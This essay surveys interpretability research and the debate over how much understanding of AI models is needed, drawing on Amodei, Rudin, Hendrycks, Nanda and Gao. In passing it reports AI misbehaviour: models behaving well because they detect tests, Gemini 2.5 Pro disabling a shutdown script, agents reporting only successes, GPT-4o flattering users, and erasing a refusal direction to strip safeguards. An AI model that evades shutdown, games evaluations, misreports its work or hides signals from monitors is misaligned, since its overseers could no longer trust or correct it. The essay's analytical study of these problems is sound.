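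Most current methods for studying the inside of neural networks are designed for transformers, but network designs have continued to change. In a transformer, a researcher can see which earlier words an attention head draws on. Models such as Mamba mix earlier words into a fixed-size memory, so the researcher has to follow information through each update. Many experiments measure how an intervention changes the next word, but diffusion language models fill in many words at once.

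Even a modest change in architecture can make a network harder to understand. Many recent transformers divide some layers into "experts", small networks of which only a few run for each token. If a researcher alters an activation in one layer, different experts may run in later layers. The output then reflects both changes, which are hard to separate. The number of possible combinations of experts can also be very large. A layer that uses 2 of 8 experts has 28 combinations, while one that uses 8 of 256 has about 410 trillion.

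When a new design appears, researchers can reuse some of their earlier work. They have adapted steering, model editing and some circuit methods to designs like Mamba, with varying success. A new design can also happen to be easier to understand, as Cammarata found with newer image networks.

### Amodei's race

In 2025, Amodei described the situation as a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable to deploy it in total ignorance of how it worked. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on this within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect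 most model problems" by 2027.

With 2027 only weeks away, the published evidence falls well short of that goal. Anthropic has used internal methods to audit models before release and found that some suspected, without saying so, that they were being tested. But Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If he was right, Anthropic had found 3% or less of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

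The goal is also hard to check, because knowing whether a method detects most problems requires knowing how many there are. Researchers can plant 20 problems in a model and count how many an auditor finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

Amodei wanted to slow the growth in AI performance as well as speed up interpretability research. He argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. In September 2026 he went further and urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

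### When AI does the research

By then performance seemed to be rising even faster. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its estimate for capabilities more generally was also about double, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, would mean AI systems developing their own successors.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. At 1.9 times the old pace, two years of progress take a little over one year, so a lead like the one Amodei wanted would give only about half as much time.

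AI can speed up interpretability too. Agents already describe neurons and trace circuits, and they can test their own hypotheses by ablating parts of a model. This work used to depend on people inspecting one part at a time. The experiments also often need little compute, whereas testing a new idea for training a large model may mean waiting for a run that needs a lot.

How much the agents help depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose that agents do their share ten times as fast, while people need as long as before to check the results:

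speed-up = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/10)

Here c is the share of the original work that is checking. The research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast if c is a tenth, but only 1.8 times as fast if c is half.

Checking is likely to be a large share of the work in interpretability, because the automatic scores are weak. Heap and colleagues' results on random networks suggest that an agent trying to maximise a description score may favour features that respond to single words. Barez and colleagues warn that one model's systematic error can affect every feature it describes, and that agents may report only their successes. They also cite evidence that models trained to put activations into words often work out the original prompt and guess an explanation from it.

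They suggest that people review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million explanations, which would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work at five minutes each. Reviewing a few thousand would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but could easily miss a rare and dangerous mistake.

It also isn't yet clear whether agents gain much from looking inside a model. In a study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents were better at auditing a misaligned model when they could read descriptions of its activations. But Barez and colleagues cite another study in which tools for looking inside a model gave agents no clear advantage over examining its behaviour.

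For now, AI probably does more to improve models' performance than to improve our understanding of them. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, in which an agent can check its own progress, and much of the work of improving a model fits that description. Nobody can make an equivalent estimate for interpretability until researchers agree on what to measure. The most promising measures are those that an agent can't satisfy with an explanation that is merely plausible, such as Goodfire's test of replacing a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description. If tests like that become routine, agents could improve explanations by trial and error, much as engineers already improve models.

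## How much understanding is needed, and could we do without it?

If our understanding of neural networks keeps falling behind their performance, people will have to decide how much understanding they can do without. Discussions of this question usually start with medicine, because doctors have long prescribed treatments that nobody could explain.

### Aspirin, lithium and X-rays

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that accuracy and reliability matter more than explainability in medical AI. Doctors gave people aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. They trust both drugs because of trials and long experience. London added that medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is a poor guide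 to whether a treatment helps.

A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s supports him. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Doctors had a plausible mechanism, and only counting deaths showed that they were wrong.

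In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommended thorough testing of medical models, rather than explanations of single decisions, for assurance about a particular patient's diagnosis. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may highlight one area, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to cloudy lung tissue, the outline of the heart or an artery there. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the model noticed what a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues thought explanations could still help developers look for patterns across many cases.

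In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect doctors from a bad model. They asked 457 clinicians to work out why patients in written cases could not breathe properly. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also built biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The difference between those two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

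But London's comparison holds only if the product people use is the same as the one tested, and if the trials resemble real use. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trials, but a company may retrain its model or change the model's instructions every few weeks. Companies sold thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness without properly testing it in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with malformations. People likewise use a general-purpose language model for many things that its testers never tried.

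The biggest difference between testing a drug and testing a model is that some models can tell when they are being tested, whereas a molecule cannot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. Drug researchers try to keep patients from knowing who is getting the real drug, but nobody yet has a dependable way to keep a capable model from working out that it is being tested.

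So the comparison suits some systems much better than others. A hospital can freeze an X-ray classifier, test it on its own machines and check the diagnoses against what later happens to the patients. Testing is much less reassuring for an agent that can send email, run programs and tell when it is being tested.

The Stanford linguist Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large, varied teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects these tests to stop working as the stakes rise and models face more determined opponents.

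His main example is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. But OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem, which was obvious to people within days, and the company withdrew the update only after users complained.

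### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read from the start, instead of opaque models explained afterwards. If a simpler model used to explain an opaque one gives the same answer only 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten. If it always gives the same answer, people can use it instead and discard the opaque model.

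Her best-known example uses the Florida data on which ProPublica had tested COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS produced these rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
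4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply the list. It predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two previous offences, but not for a 35-year-old with three. A defendant can also spot a mistake in the record, which is much harder with a questionnaire of more than 100 items and a secret formula.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, though neither is very accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on these data, while a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Rudin argues that many different models usually do about equally well on problems like this, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. When much of the outcome depends on luck or on facts missing from the record, a complex model can learn little more than a simple one.

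Readable rules can still be unfair. The first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no previous offences. People can at least see the rule and object to it.

Simple models tend to match opaque ones in accuracy when the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age, blood pressure or missed payments. Caruana's readable pneumonia model, for example, was about as accurate as the earlier neural networks. Photographs, sound and ordinary text are harder for simple models, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin and colleagues tried to make an image network more readable by having it compare parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. On a collection of bird photographs, this lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary versions of the same networks. The comparisons also depend on the network's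 measure of similarity, which may not match a person's judgment.

Attempts to build readable language models have had greater drawbacks. In 2023 John Hewitt and colleagues built one that gives every word a fixed set of meanings and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Editing one meaning has a fairly predictable effect. But the model needed 170 million parameters to match an ordinary one with 124 million, and it still used a transformer, as hard to read as before, to set the weight on each meaning.

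In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. These models have so few connections that researchers can follow how one does a simple task. In the programming language Python, for example, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one. One neuron in the model responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, so the model writes the matching mark.

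Circuits like this were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so no company will train a large model this way unless the method becomes far cheaper.

However, a lender does not necessarily need a readable language model. It could use an opaque model to help design a short scoring rule, then check the rule and make decisions with the rule alone. This suits decisions that can be made well with a short rule, but it won't produce an assistant that can hold a conversation.

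### Do complex systems have readable parts?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question whether a large model can be explained in a way people can understand. They compare such models with the weather, living things and minds. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. A driver often can't explain why one parking space looked better than the next, because too many small influences went into the choice.

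Their most precise argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's, is about size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model. If a paragraph could replace the weights, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter summary has to leave out unusual cases, and those are often where a model does harm.

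Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. In 2021, for example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. When the team changed the format slightly, the parts it had identified explained less of the behaviour.

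They would put less money into mechanistic interpretability and more into representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model. Hendrycks helped develop this approach. They point out that removing whole layers often changes a model's behaviour very little, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any single part.

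The weather comparison also supports the case for understanding the parts. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physicists know how their motion produces pressure and temperature, and computer forecasts use equations based on that physics. Nobody has equally reliable laws for the patterns inside a language model. A direction for "honesty" may work on one model and fail on the next, and it would be hard to say why without some knowledge of the parts.

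Potts replies that networks should be easier to study than living cells, and biologists have not given up on cells. Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, the argument about size applies mainly to complete accounts of a network, not to explanations of a single behavior, such as how a model closes a quotation mark.

Hendrycks and Hiscott were too harsh when they called the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent", since looking inside models has helped with audits and made it possible to monitor them with much less compute. But many of those successes came from probes and steering directions, the kind of tool they recommended, and few depended on a detailed account of a model's parts.

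### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped to fully understand how networks work. It now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task on today's models to stand in for it, and measures whether a method helps. Nanda also told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

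Much of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had studied for much of 2024. The researchers kept reducing the difference between the original activations and the autoencoders' versions of them, but they did not know how small the difference had to be or what a smaller one would let them do. They learned more by trying the autoencoders on real tasks, where the results were often disappointing. They consider a task useful if success at it would convince them that they were closer to the real goal.

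The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they added that shutting down had priority, it complied every time, so they did not need to examine the activations.

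The team still leaves some room for research driven by curiosity, but usually sets a deadline. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and a researcher who wants to continue must deliberately choose to. The team is much less enthusiastic about studying very small networks, because their quirks may not appear in large ones. Its members disagree about how much basic science to fund, but they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it.

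Anthropic made a similar move more gradually. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its text and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team shifted partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and partly because agents had attacked real systems and people wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

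The team still does two kinds of basic science. It studies model cognition, now at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly in terms of small parts. It also studies generalisation, or how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. Generalisation matters in practice because alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its makers intend, often generalises poorly, according to Lindsey. Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

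Lindsey's group differs from DeepMind's in how it uses tasks. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his researchers tend to take an odd behaviour and try many methods until they understand it. They find a measurable task useful for checking the result at the end, but not for guiding the work along the way. The DeepMind team admires the results but thinks most researchers would get lost working this way.

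Both changes are evidence of what experienced researchers expect to be useful soon. They are weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, because a company worried about its next release has good reason to prefer quick results even if slower work would eventually succeed.

### The case for full understanding

Gao defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay giving his personal opinion. He compares current methods to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer little information and can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state as it runs, so the programmer quickly finds mistaken assumptions they hadn't noticed.

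Gao is also thinking about future models, which may be very different from today's. People sometimes fix software by changing settings until it works, but the fix may stop working at any time because nobody knows why it helped. He thinks the same is true of many current safety methods. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice when a new model will break it.

The DeepMind team's main worry about ambitious research is that researchers cannot tell whether they are making progress. Gao replies that they can. They can replace a neuron's activations with values predicted from its explanation and measure how much worse the model performs, as Goodfire later did. They can also remove everything outside a circuit and check whether the circuit still performs its task. On the strictest versions of these tests, he says, every existing method scores zero. He takes this as a reason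 to work on the tests, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour, because a paper that explains the same behaviour more strictly may look no more impressive than the previous paper.

His evidence of progress starts with Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of how GPT-2 picks the right name to end a sentence. The explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels (numbers the head passes on), or more than 1,500 channels in all, and it didn't cover the neurons. In OpenAI's sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

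The test was also somewhat stricter than the earlier study's. To remove a part, researchers often replace its activation with an average. The earlier study averaged over examples of the task, which can leave useful information behind. In the quotation-mark task, the average would still reflect that every example contains a quotation mark. Gao and colleagues averaged over the whole training data, which removes that information.

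Gao accepts that this compares new models, built to be readable, with an existing one. He also says that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much less readable than those in the published circuits. His next goal is a readable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model with 117 million weights. Researchers might learn from it how to make a readable GPT-2. He also suggests linking a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow range of text, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one.

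A commenter on the essay objected that "full understanding" has no clear meaning. No one can hold every detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Backup parts in the model make even a well-supported answer hard to get, and the commenter saw little reason to call that aim ambitious. The commenter still wanted people to do the research, because its results may carry over to very different models.

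Supporters of the ambitious aim object to judging research only by performance on tasks, because the scores can miss what researchers learn. Suppose a probe catches 90 of 100 deceptive answers and a second language model that reads the text catches 92. The probe scores lower even if building it taught researchers how deception works, while the second model may teach them nothing. Tools that describe activations in words are hard to judge for this reason. They can help people find problems, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description.

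The DeepMind team replies that tasks can measure understanding. Researchers can give a model a hidden objective and see whether others find it, or use an explanation to predict something nobody has yet observed. This answers the complaint if laboratories choose such tasks, but it helps less if the next release is a month away and the tool is judged only by how many bad answers it catches.

Another commenter saw a deeper problem, which was that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. That is true, but the examples are selective, because people whose curiosity led nowhere are forgotten. A stronger reason to keep some ambitious research is that almost every practical method looks for a warning signal and acts on it, and a model under pressure to remove the signal may learn to hide it. If researchers knew how the behaviour behind the signal arose,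 they could try to change its cause, though so far they have rarely managed this in a large model.

### Could understanding do harm?

Some people worry that interpretability speeds up AI progress, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked at what an image network had learned and used their findings to design a more accurate one. Research on attention sinks and on how transformers recall information later helped designers build cheaper language models. Potts presents much of this evidence as good news and wants interpretability to produce more improvements like these, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should count them as a drawback.

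Understanding how neural networks work seems to have contributed only modestly to their efficiency so far, since most gains came from trial and error. But companies may be keeping their most useful findings secret, and the contribution could grow if AI agents become able to turn an explanation into a better design within days.

Understanding can also help people remove safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in 13 open chat models, a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses a request. People now erase that direction, which is an easy way to make models that refuse almost nothing. But removing safeguards was already cheap. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The 2024 finding therefore added less danger than it might seem, and it also gave defenders a signal to monitor.

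The evidence is better for the worry about false confidence, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's risks. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models, and readable models can have the same problem. In experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula. Participants who could see a short formula were better at predicting its estimates. But participants who could see how the formula worked were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much to take in.

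These studies tested doctors and members of the public, not specialists auditing a language model. Specialists may be more careful, but they have also believed explanations that later failed. A company that wants to release a model has an extra reason to accept a reassuring explanation. When an inspection of a model's insides finds no faults, it would be safer to treat that result as weak evidence until the same method has found similar faults that were planted.

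### What each side would pay for

The positions are easier to compare by asking how their supporters would spend money, and what would show that they had spent it badly.

| Position | What it would fund | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing is enough | Realistic tests, outside testers, monitoring after release | Models pass the best tests and then cause harm that a check of their activations would have caught |
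| Use readable models | Simple models for courts, hospitals and lenders; cheaper sparse networks | Opaque models stay much more accurate on these decisions after serious work on readable ones |
| Study broad patterns, not small parts | Probes, steering and representation engineering | These tools keep failing on new models for reasons that only an analysis of the parts reveals |
| Judge methods by tasks | Short projects on current safety problems | Methods that win on the tasks fail on later models, while slower research produces methods that last |
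| Seek full understanding | Small readable networks and stricter tests of explanations | Complete accounts of small networks turn out not to help with larger ones |

The security exercises in which Claude models reached real systems only partly test the first row, because Anthropic examined the activations afterwards, when it knew which moments to look at. To show that testing was not enough, Anthropic would need a check that flags such an event before it happens without also flagging thousands of harmless sessions.

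A fair experiment would give two groups of auditors the same models, time and money, and let only one group see the activations. Some of the models should have faults, some should have none, and some should behave well only when they detect a test. Neither group should get the training data, which some auditors had in the study of a planted objective. If the group without access to the activations did just as well, laboratories would have a good reason to spend more on testing.

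Full understanding is the hardest position to refute, because its supporters can always ask for more time. Gao's goal of a readable GPT-1 helps because it concerns a particular model and he has described how to test the explanations. Supporters could set a date for reaching it and say in advance how much worse the model may perform when its activations are replaced with values predicted from those explanations.
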